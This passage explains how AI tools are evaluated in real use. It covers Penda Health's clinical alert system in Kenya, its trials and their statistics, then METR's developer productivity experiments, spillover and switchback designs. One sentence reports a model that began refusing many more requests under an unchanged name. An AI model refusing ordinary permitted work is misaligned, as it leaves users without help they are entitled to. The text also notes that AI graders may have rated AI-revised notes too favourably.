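which is still 5% when p is 3%. Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, so 3% could mean 30 harmful replies a day if clinicians used the tool at every visit.

In a larger review, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They judged that 7.8% of the system's replies contained a potentially harmful recommendation, which was a major concern in 2.5% of replies and a minor one in 5.3%. If the true rate were 7.8%, an audit of 99 replies would find no harmful recommendations only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. At the 2.5% rate for major concerns, an audit of that size would find none 8% of the time.

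Clinicians at least partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of 115 cases (58%). When their own first notes contained a safety problem, they used the tool's advice to reduce the risk in only 22% of cases. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance. This may be partly because, in many of the major cases, the tool had endorsed or failed to flag a mistake already in the notes. A clinician could "adopt" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually required a change. Clinicians changed nothing in response to the tool in 62% of the visits.

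Clinicians often didn't ask for advice at all. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) examined the system's logs from the first version's first eight months and found that clinicians had used the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits. Use rose from 4% to 47% over that period, and some clinics had passed 60% by the end. Korom and colleagues put use of the first version at about 60% of visits, which is high for those eight months.

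In interviews, clinicians said they skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. They also complained of slow internet connections, suggestions of drugs that Kenyan pharmacies don't stock, and a local cough syrup that the tool mistook for an antibiotic. Yet 99.5% of their ratings of its replies were positive, so these ratings were a poor guide to how often they would use it. A button is also limited as a safety measure, because a clinician has to suspect a mistake before pressing it.

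### Alerts in the background

The second version, from January 2025, runs automatically. Whenever a clinician fills in an important field, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick and means the model flagged no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing, although the clinician can still leave the decision unchanged.

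Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first tried checking the record when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early design, closing a red window counted as leaving a field, which triggered another check and sometimes another red window. After the launch, replies slowed because many clinicians were using the tool at once, and engineers had to bring the average back under three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to slower reasoning models because advice is of little use after the clinician has made a decision.

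The harder problem was alert fatigue, in which people see so many unhelpful warnings that they start dismissing the important ones too. This means a more sensitive tool can prevent fewer mistakes. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 of 1,000 visits contain a dangerous error. With a strict threshold, the tool catches 35 of them and raises 35 false alarms. Half the alerts are real, and clinicians act on 80% of those, correcting 28 errors. With a looser threshold, the tool catches 45 errors but raises 255 false alarms. If clinicians now act on only 40% of the real alerts, they correct 18 errors.

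Penda adjusted the thresholds by rewriting the model's instructions and adding examples of each colour. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still triggered a red alert because a clinician can't safely choose tests or a diagnosis without them. Gaps in patient histories had triggered too many red alerts in early tests, so Penda made that rule more lenient. It added the yellow bell for problems that didn't justify an interruption, and the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

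When doctors later graded a sample of visits, they found diagnostic errors in 46% of those where the last check of the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. Error rates in the choice of tests did not clearly vary by colour. Interruptions were still common, because at least one part of the record was red on its first check in about 45% of visits at the start of the rollout.

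### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues, who work at Penda and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits, although the two groups in their breakdown add up to 39,579. OpenAI funded the study and selected the 108 doctors who graded the notes of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

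After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. The published figures imply that the doctors who graded the visits found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% and 49%. But two doctors grading the same visit often disagreed, and their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance.

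The tool was much less effective in the first month. Clinicians who could see the alerts ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as colleagues for whom the tool ran silently. Penda then appointed enthusiastic users to coach their colleagues and told each clinician how they ranked at resolving red alerts. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%, and in diagnostic errors from 6% to 16%.

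Korom and colleagues credit this encouragement. But Penda also sped up the software and improved the instructions during the first month, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the encouragement from that of these changes. The first month's estimate for treatment errors was also imprecise, with an interval from 3% more errors to 11% fewer.

Clinicians seemed to learn from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool, and stayed between 45% and 50% in the group without it. Clinicians with the tool may have made fewer mistakes before any advice arrived, or learned to write notes that don't trigger an alert. The extra care made their visits longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 in the other group.

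The benefit looked larger when language models did the grading. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool and o3 found 19.1% fewer, compared with 12.7% when doctors graded. Clinicians had revised their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model, so other OpenAI models may have graded those notes too favourably. Korom and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that the models agreed with the doctors slightly better than the doctors agreed with one another. That level of agreement doesn't rule out bias. If a model missed an extra 5 errors per 100 visits in the AI group only, its agreement with the doctors on those visits would fall by at most 5 percentage points, but the apparent benefit would rise from 7 fewer errors per 100 visits to 12.

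Patients reported no clear difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). About 60% of patients have no recorded answer. Patients' behaviour could also be a misleading measure. Those who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted an antibiotic and received one.

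### What a reviewer can't see

The doctors who found fewer errors were judging care from written records. If AI Consult prompts a clinician to write down an examination that would have happened anyway, the record improves without any change in care. If a clinician misses a symptom and leaves it out, the record may look consistent but still be wrong.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem with a different tool at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, read feedback from a language model and wrote a revised plan. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient independently, and later compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which. Patients with relevant symptoms were also offered laboratory tests for malaria, anaemia and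 urinary infections, which provided some evidence that didn't depend on anyone's opinion.

The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who later read the records preferred the revised plans, but the doctors who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. They didn't detect significantly more disease. They followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

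This shows that ratings from people who read the notes can improve while ratings from people who know the patient barely do, so evaluators need to follow what happens to patients. It doesn't show that AI Consult's gains were limited to the notes, because health workers in Kano have less clinical training than Penda's clinical officers and said they would normally have referred 77% of the Kano patients to a doctor.

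### Why the trial randomised clinicians

A trial that did so began at Penda four days after the 2025 study ended. Its sponsor had already published the trial's aims in PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025). The main aim was to reduce the number of patients who came back with an unresolved problem or needed emergency care.

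Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients between April and July 2025. The patients didn't know which group they were in, and neither did the research assistants who phoned them after 3 and 14 days or the family doctors who decided whether a reported problem counted as a treatment failure. The researchers compared patients by their clinician's assigned group, whether or not the clinician paid attention to the alerts, so the result estimates the effect of providing the tool.

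Randomising patients would have been simpler to analyse, but each clinician would have had to switch the tool on for one patient and off for the next, and would have remembered its earlier advice while it was off. The fall in first-check red alerts in 2025 suggests that clinicians do carry such lessons over. Patients without the tool would therefore have received some of its benefit, and the measured difference would have shrunk. Assigning clinicians reduces this interference but doesn't remove it, because clinicians in the same clinic could still exchange ideas.

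A trial that assigns whole groups of patients in this way is a cluster-randomised trial, and each clinician's patients form a cluster. Its price is that patients in a cluster tend to have similar results. A careful clinician's patients do a little better than average and a careless one's a little worse, so the hundredth patient of the same clinician adds less information than the first patient of a new one. The design effect measures the loss:

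$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here m is the number of patients per clinician, and ρ (rho) is the intracluster correlation, the share of the variation in results that lies between clinicians. Clustering loses no information if ρ is 0, but if ρ is 1, all of a clinician's patients have the same result, and the trial provides only as much information as it would with one patient per clinician.

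The researchers analysed 9,347 patients, or about 91 per clinician. With an illustrative ρ of 0.01, the design effect is

$$1+(91-1)\times0.01=1.9$$

and the 9,347 patients carry as much information as about 4,900 independent ones. A correlation that looks negligible has cost the trial nearly half its sample. Had the researchers assigned the 16 clinics instead, with about 584 patients in each, the same ρ would have given a design effect of 6.8 and an effective sample of about 1,400. Assigning clinicians was a compromise between spillover and precision.

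When planning the trial, Agweyu and colleagues assumed a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006. This assumption seems to have been about right. Their published confidence interval is roughly 1.2 times as wide as one that ignores clustering, which implies a design effect near 1.4, although the adjustment for clinics also affects the width.

### Two results that point in opposite directions

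Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. The unadjusted odds of failure were slightly higher with the tool (odds ratio 1.08). The main analysis, which adjusted for clinician and clinic, gave lower odds with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

This can happen when the groups draw their patients from different places. In an invented example, one clinic treats sicker patients than another, and three-quarters of its patients happen to see a clinician who has the tool. At the other clinic, a quarter do.

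| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

Patients do better with the tool in both clinics, but it looks harmful in the combined figures because most patients with the tool come from the clinic where failure is more common with or without it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

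The trial's adjustment works on the same principle. For a patient of clinician j at clinic k, the model takes the form

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\beta T_j+u_j+v_k$$

where p is the chance of treatment failure and T is 1 if the clinician has the tool and 0 if not. The terms u and v allow each clinician and each clinic to have a higher or lower failure rate than average. What remains is β, the effect of the tool, and e to the power β is the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77.

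The trial's groups were uneven within each clinic. At Zimmerman, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. The numbers were 90 and 585 at Pipeline, and 329 and 24 at Kawangware. Penda had split its clinicians clinic by clinic for the 2025 study, but the trial's published method describes no such split. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. This is a likely explanation, but confirming it would require each clinic's failure counts. A few clinicians with many failures could have a similar effect, because the statistical model partly attributes patients' results to the clinician they saw.

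The adjusted figure is the better estimate, since it was the planned analysis and compares more similar patients. But it depends on a model and its interval includes 1, so neither figure establishes a difference. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the decrease in the adjusted odds, and readers could easily miss that the group with the tool had slightly more failures.

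The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics also favoured the tool. However, each clinic had so few failures of its own that the calculation pulled its estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates are not separate confirmations.

### Better plans on paper

The notes clearly improved. An expert panel rated 2,000 visits, and with the tool the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for the completeness of the notes. All three differences were very unlikely to be due to chance. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, without the extra three minutes seen in the 2025 study.

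Specific decisions changed much less. Before the trial, the sponsor had named high blood pressure, diabetes, child malnutrition and antibiotic use as areas where clearer information could make a significant difference. Clinicians with the tool diagnosed new cases of high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible adults, compared with 5.5% without it. They handled antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients, compared with 46%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the antibiotic figures cover only 315 patients. The trial also found no improvement in malaria prescribing or the diagnosis of malnutrition. There was a modest financial gain, as spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient after adjustment, while the language model cost 4 cents.

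One reason may be that clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. The ignored alerts are too few to account for that figure, so the panel must also have objected to at least half of the partial responses.

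GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026, and a newer one might detect problems that it missed. But when 92% of the red alerts are already acceptable, better wording or reasoning in those alerts can bring only limited gains. Penda might gain more from learning why clinicians follow only part of a recommendation. A clinician who accepts a new diagnosis but not the test that would confirm it may be saving the patient money, for instance, or running late.

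### What a null result on a rare outcome means

Even a tool that changed more decisions would have had trouble showing a benefit in this trial, because treatment rarely failed in either group. The number of patients needed per group, before any allowance for clustering, is approximately

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with the tool, and the z's depend on how sure the researchers want to be. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the trial's statistical power), the z's are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

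The researchers planned to detect a halving of treatment failures from 2% to 1%, for which the formula gives about 2,300 patients per group. With their design effect of 1.5 and an allowance for 10% of patients dropping out, that comes to about 7,700 in total, and they aimed for 9,000. The trial was therefore large enough for its stated purpose. But halving treatment failures would be a remarkable achievement for a tool that only comments on notes. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, the formula gives

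$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.0196+0.0148)}{(0.005)^2}\approx10{,}800$$

patients per group. With the illustrative design effect of 1.9, this becomes about 20,500 per group, or 41,000 in total. If AI Consult really prevented a quarter of treatment failures, a trial of 9,347 patients would have had only about a 30% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Following more patients of the same clinicians would not be enough. As m grows, the effective sample approaches the number of clinicians divided by ρ, which is 103/0.01, or 10,300. That is less than half of the 21,600 independent patients the comparison needs, so a larger trial would have to recruit more clinicians. Choosing a more common outcome would greatly reduce the number of patients needed. To detect a fall from 20% to 15%, the same proportional reduction, researchers need only about 900 patients per group before adjusting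 for clustering. They could get a higher rate by enrolling sicker patients, but the result would then apply to fewer of the people Penda treats.

A large reduction in errors can produce a very small change in patients' health. The 2025 study found about 7 fewer treatment errors per 100 visits. If 1 in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, avoiding them would lower the failure rate by only 0.14 percentage points, from 2.0% to 1.86%. A trial would need about 150,000 patients per group to detect that, even without clustering. The 1 in 50 is a guess, but Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves. His colleague Bilal Mateen told NPR that a trial would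 need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The confidence interval is therefore more informative than "not significant". An interval from 0.55 to 1.08 makes a halving of the odds of failure unlikely, although a second analysis, which pooled the clinics, gave 0.50 to 1.12, with a halving at its lower limit. A large increase in failures is also unlikely. The interval is consistent with no effect and with a reduction of a quarter, which would be well worth 4 cents a patient. Neither this result nor the better treatment plans prove whether the tool helps patients.

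The result also applies only to what the researchers counted. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his pulse was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert, she said, she would have sent him home. If his cold had then cleared up, the researchers might well have counted his treatment as successful after a phone call 14 days later.

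Safety is even harder to establish, because the worst harms are the rarest. Fourteen patients whose clinicians had the tool went to hospital or died, compared with 17 in the other group. Reviewers attributed none of these cases to the tool, and the University of Birmingham announced that the tool was safe. The adjusted odds ratio for hospitalisation or death was 0.77, the same as for treatment failure, but its interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94. These data are compatible with the tool preventing two-thirds of such events or nearly doubling them.

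## Selection, spillover and changing tools in field experiments

Random assignment makes the two groups in a trial comparable, but it doesn't determine who agrees to take part, how the groups affect each other, or whether anyone still uses the tool when the results come out. METR, which also had project maintainers review code that passed SWE-bench's tests, ran into several of these problems when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers.

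### Tasks assigned by coin flip

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Between February and June 2025, the programmers listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do, including bug reports and feature requests. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

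Because the coin flip assigned tasks and not people, the same programmer could have AI for one task and not for the next, so a fast programmer was less likely to tilt the result by landing in one group. The effect was the change in average completion time:

$$S=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI allowed}]}{\mathbb{E}[\text{time with AI disallowed}]}-1$$

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval +2% to +39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed AI had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

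Becker and colleagues had the programmers define each task before the coin flip because other common measures of output can rise without any gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, went back to ten of the programmers and found that they had added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task with AI as without it. The rough central estimate was 1.83. If that estimate is right, a study that counted lines per hour would have reported a gain of about 50% (1.83 divided by 1.19) for work that took 19% longer.

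The confidence interval covers chance variation among tasks like these, but not differences between settings. The projects in this study averaged more than a million lines of code and the programmers knew them well, which isn't true of most programming work. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimated that if the effect varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials, repeated trials could plausibly find results anywhere from −55% to +193%.

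### The tasks that never entered the trial

METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and newer AI tools. Over more than 800 tasks, the estimated change in completion time with AI was −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). The difference between the original study's +19% and the returning developers' −18% is somewhat larger than chance would usually produce, although the +19% includes six developers who didn't return. But METR considers the new data unreliable for estimating how much AI was helping.

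More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. METR mainly blames rising expectations of AI, but it had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

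An invented example shows how much this can matter. A developer has eight ordinary tasks that take 2 hours each by hand, and two that take 10 hours each by hand but suit AI very well.

| | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 16 hours | 15.2 hours | −5% |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 20 hours | 4 hours | −80% |
| All ten tasks | 36 hours | 19.2 hours | −47% |

If the developer submits only the ordinary tasks, the trial's estimate is −5%, which is correct for those tasks but badly wrong for the developer's work overall. Recruiting more developers who do the same would only narrow the interval around −5%. The estimate also depends on how the tasks are averaged. METR's early trial used a regression on the logarithm of time, which weights short and long tasks equally. With all ten tasks included, that method would give about −30%, because the two long tasks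 would count for only a fifth of the result.

METR thinks that its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI but that the bias is limited, because only a minority of developers and tasks were affected. A minority of tasks can still cause a large bias, as in the example, where a fifth of the tasks account for 95% of the time saved. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. So developers may have some idea of where AI helps, and the tasks they held back may well have gained more than the ones they submitted. The trial has no data on the tasks they held back, so the size of that difference is unknown.

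Some developers also left tasks unfinished when those tasks were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. This is a different problem because it undoes the random assignment. If developers tend to abandon the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the finished tasks in that group will be shorter on average, and AI will look less useful than it is.

### Timing someone who runs several agents

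Completion time can be hard to define even for a task that stays in the trial. Some developers in the follow-up worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and told METR they had trouble saying how long a task had taken.

Suppose a developer starts three agents on three tasks at nine o'clock and finishes all three at eleven. By hand, each task would have taken 90 minutes. If the developer records two hours for every task, AI appears to have increased the time per task by 33%. If the developer divides the two hours by three, each task took 40 minutes, and AI reduced the time by 56%. The second figure is closer to what an employer wants to know, but a developer who also answered email that morning would have to estimate how much of the two hours to count. If the developer was also working on a task that the trial had assigned to be done by hand, interruptions from the agents could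 lengthen that task, which would make AI look better.

METR has considered several other designs. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop developers from choosing tasks with the random assignment in mind. But even more developers might then refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise. Shorter experiments with higher pay would make developers more willing to follow the rules. Giving everyone the same task would remove the choice of tasks.

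METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) tried the last of these in a pilot. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for training an AI model, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing. But the pilot compares two AI models on one task and doesn't estimate Δ, the difference between having AI and not having it.

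### Asking people how much AI helps

A survey avoids these difficulties because nobody has to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three differently worded questions about the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times.

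Speed and value can differ because people change what they do when some of it becomes cheap. In a note on measuring productivity, METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes four documents and four code changes in an eight-hour day, at an hour each. AI halves the time for a code change, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight changes. There are two ways to calculate the gain in speed:

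$$\text{old tasks: }\frac{8\text{ hours}}{6\text{ hours}}=1.33\qquad\text{new tasks: }\frac{12\text{ hours}}{8\text{ hours}}=1.50$$

The first compares how long the old day's work takes with and without AI, and the second does the same for the new day's work. If the engineer chooses tasks sensibly, the gain in value lies between the two. The range widens quickly as AI improves. If AI cuts a code change from five hours to one, the gains are 67% on old tasks and 200% on new ones, and the gain in value is 124% under METR's assumptions about how the engineer values each kind of work. A researcher who uses AI to build a dashboard that would have taken a month by hand appears to have saved a month, but might never have built it without AI.

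The survey's larger weakness is that respondents may misjudge their own gains. In the early-2025 trial, tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI, but the developers believed they had taken 0.80 times as long, an error of a factor of about 1.5. If METR's survey respondents overestimated their gains by the same factor, the reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times would shrink to between 0.9 and 1.3 times. The respondents may well judge better than the 2025 developers did because they have had more practice with the tools, but nobody has tested whether they do.

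METR has its own reasons for caution about the survey. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. Its own staff, who know about the earlier mismatch, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents reported gains of at least ten times on two or more of the questions about value. METR could look at public work by two of them, and it concluded that both had overstated the change. It still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and can cover work that no trial has reached. That seems right as long as nobody treats the answers as measurements.

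Company records are another substitute for a trial. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else, in which case a standard economic model gives

$$U=M^{\beta}=8^{0.5}\approx2.8$$

where U is the increase in a researcher's output, M the increase in code and β the share of time spent coding. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as wordy, M falls to about 4.4 and U to 2.1. Some of the new code may also be barely useful. Kwa's best guess is around 2.5, and some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

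METR had much better evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. There was no control group, so that estimate depends on ruling out other causes one by one.

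### When one group affects the other

A control group is a useful comparison only if the trial doesn't affect it. Interference occurs when giving the system to one participant changes another participant's results. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run trials of this kind. They distinguish spillover, where AI affects the control group indirectly, for instance through colleagues who share what they learned, from contamination, where members of the control group get access to AI themselves. One researcher pointed out that people in a drug trial usually can't obtain the drug on their own, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot.

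Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) shows how much contamination can dilute a result. In a trial that began in March 2026, Anthropic gave 400 randomly chosen social scientists two months of Claude Code, a coding agent. Of these, 34% used AI to clean data, but so did 25% of the control group. If using AI saved each user 10 hours of data cleaning, the average difference between the groups would be only

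$$(0.34-0.25)\times10=0.9\text{ hours}$$

After six months, the researchers with Claude Code had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but hadn't submitted or posted more papers. Six months is a short time to produce a paper, and the groups differed less in their use of AI than the design intended. Anthropic recruited only people who hadn't yet adopted coding agents. It separately followed early adopters, who produced more research than non-adopters but might have done so without the agents.

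Contamination and shared tips make the groups more alike, so the trial understates the effect. Competition for something scarce makes the trial overstate it. Suppose 20 programmers send their code changes to reviewers who can read 40 a week, choose which to read at random, and accept every change they read. Each programmer submits two changes a week without AI and four with it.

| | Changes submitted | Accepted per programmer with AI | Accepted per programmer without AI |
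|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 40 | – | 2.00 |
| Half have AI | 60 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Everyone has AI | 80 | 2.00 | – |

A trial might give AI to half of a company's programmers and find that they get twice as many changes accepted as the others, 2.67 each compared with 1.33. If the company then buys AI for everyone, each programmer gets two changes accepted, the same as before the trial. The programmers with AI gained their extra 0.67 by taking up review time that the others would have used. The same thing can happen in a marketplace, where freelancers with AI write better proposals and win jobs from those without it, while the number of jobs stays the same.

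Checking the control group for losses isn't a reliable safeguard, because a trial can overstate the gain from AI even when that group loses nothing. If the reviewers could handle 60 changes a week, they would get through everything during the trial. Programmers in the control group would still have two changes accepted each and those with AI would have four, so AI would again appear to double output. If everyone had AI, they would submit 80 changes and the reviewers could accept only 60, or three per programmer, so the real gain would be 50%.

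### Whole groups, or on and off

One remedy is to assign everyone who shares a queue or a market together, so that some offices have AI and others don't. In the example, an office where everyone has AI would show the true result of full adoption. This makes the estimate less precise, as clustering patients by clinician did in the Kenyan trial, and the loss is severe when there are only a few groups. Six offices can be split into two sets of three in 20 ways. If AI had no effect, the three offices with it would still all rank above or all rank below the other three in 2 of the 20 splits, or 10% of the time. A trial with six offices therefore can't reach the usual 5% threshold on the offices' ranking alone, however large the effect or however many people work in them. With eight offices, four in each set, there are 70 splits and the figure drops to about 3%.

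Groups also need to be separate in practice, because a freelancer in one city can bid for jobs in another, and a programmer can ask a friend at a different office for help. Researchers can reduce this spillover by choosing groups that are far apart or by blocking AI websites on the control group's computers. Some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also suggest an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and researchers can exclude their data.

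The other remedy, often called a switchback, is to turn the system on and off for everyone over time and compare the two kinds of period. A single office can then serve as its own control group. But a backlog of unreviewed changes from a week with AI doesn't vanish when the AI does. If each period lasts L days and results reflect the previous setting for the first c days, then

$$\text{measured effect}=\text{true effect}\times\left(1-\frac{c}{L}\right)$$

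provided that a coin flip decides the setting for each period. With five-day periods and one day of carry-over, the trial measures 80% of the effect. If the setting strictly alternates, the previous one is always the opposite, the loss doubles and the trial measures only 60%. Researchers can throw away the first day of every period, which removes the bias but also a fifth of the data.

Longer periods in a switchback experiment reduce carry-over but leave fewer periods to compare. Switchbacks also cannot measure effects that build up over months, such as programmers losing the habit of reading code closely. Selection can return too, because a developer who knows AI will be available again on Monday has a good reason to put off tedious tasks until then.

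### Results that go out of date

Becker and colleagues published their results in July 2025, about a month after the trial ended, which is very fast for a field experiment. By August, METR's follow-up was already using newer tools. By November 2026, the older of the two models in METR's pilot was Opus 4.6, several releases after the Claude 3.7 Sonnet used in the first trial. The 19% figure is still good evidence about early-2025 tools and about how badly people can judge their own speed, but it is no longer an estimate of AI's current effect on programmers.

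The tool can also change during a trial. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues noticed that a model had started refusing many more requests, although its name had stayed the same. If an update reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but the result applies to a mixture of versions. If it reaches some participants earlier than others, they no longer all receive the same treatment.

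Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version of the tool unchanged during the study. This makes the result easy to interpret, but that version may no longer be on sale when the study ends.

A standing trial keeps assigning people or tasks at random for as long as the system is in use, and reports a new estimate every few months. Each estimate therefore rests on less data. METR's interval for new developers ran from −15% to +9%. With a quarter of the tasks, it would have been roughly −25% to +23%, too wide to tell one version of the system from the next. A standing trial also needs a permanent supply of people willing to work without AI, and METR ran short of them.

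Repeated short trials are cheaper. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing engineers on the same set of tasks with each new AI model. Fifty tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. Each round needs different engineers, since someone who has already solved a task will be quicker at it. The tasks also have to be new to each model, since a later model may have been trained on the solutions.

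These trials also don't need an AI-free group if each one compares the newest model with the previous one, as METR's pilot did. Multiplying the speed-ups gives a cumulative speed-up, much as statisticians link yearly price changes into an index. But errors accumulate. If each of four comparisons has an independent standard error of 15%, the cumulative speed-up has a standard error of about 30%. A cumulative speed-up that starts from Opus 4.6 also leaves out how much Opus 4.6 itself helped.

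None of this shortens a study of slow effects. A school that wants to know whether pupils learn less after a year with a chatbot has to wait a year. It can still define the treatment as a subscription, including updates, rather than a particular model. The result will be harder to explain because nobody can say which version caused it, but the subscription is what the school would be buying.

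## Testing at new sites and under new conditions

A trial's result depends on where the trial ran as well as when. An eye-screening system that works in a teaching hospital may fail in a village clinic with a different camera, and testing more patients at the hospital would not reveal that failure. Evaluators therefore test systems in places, on people or with equipment that the developers did not use when building them.

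### Three kinds of change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build a system and the data it meets in use. If x stands for the inputs, such as a patient's readings, and y for the truth, such as whether the patient is ill, the way they occur together can be split up in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

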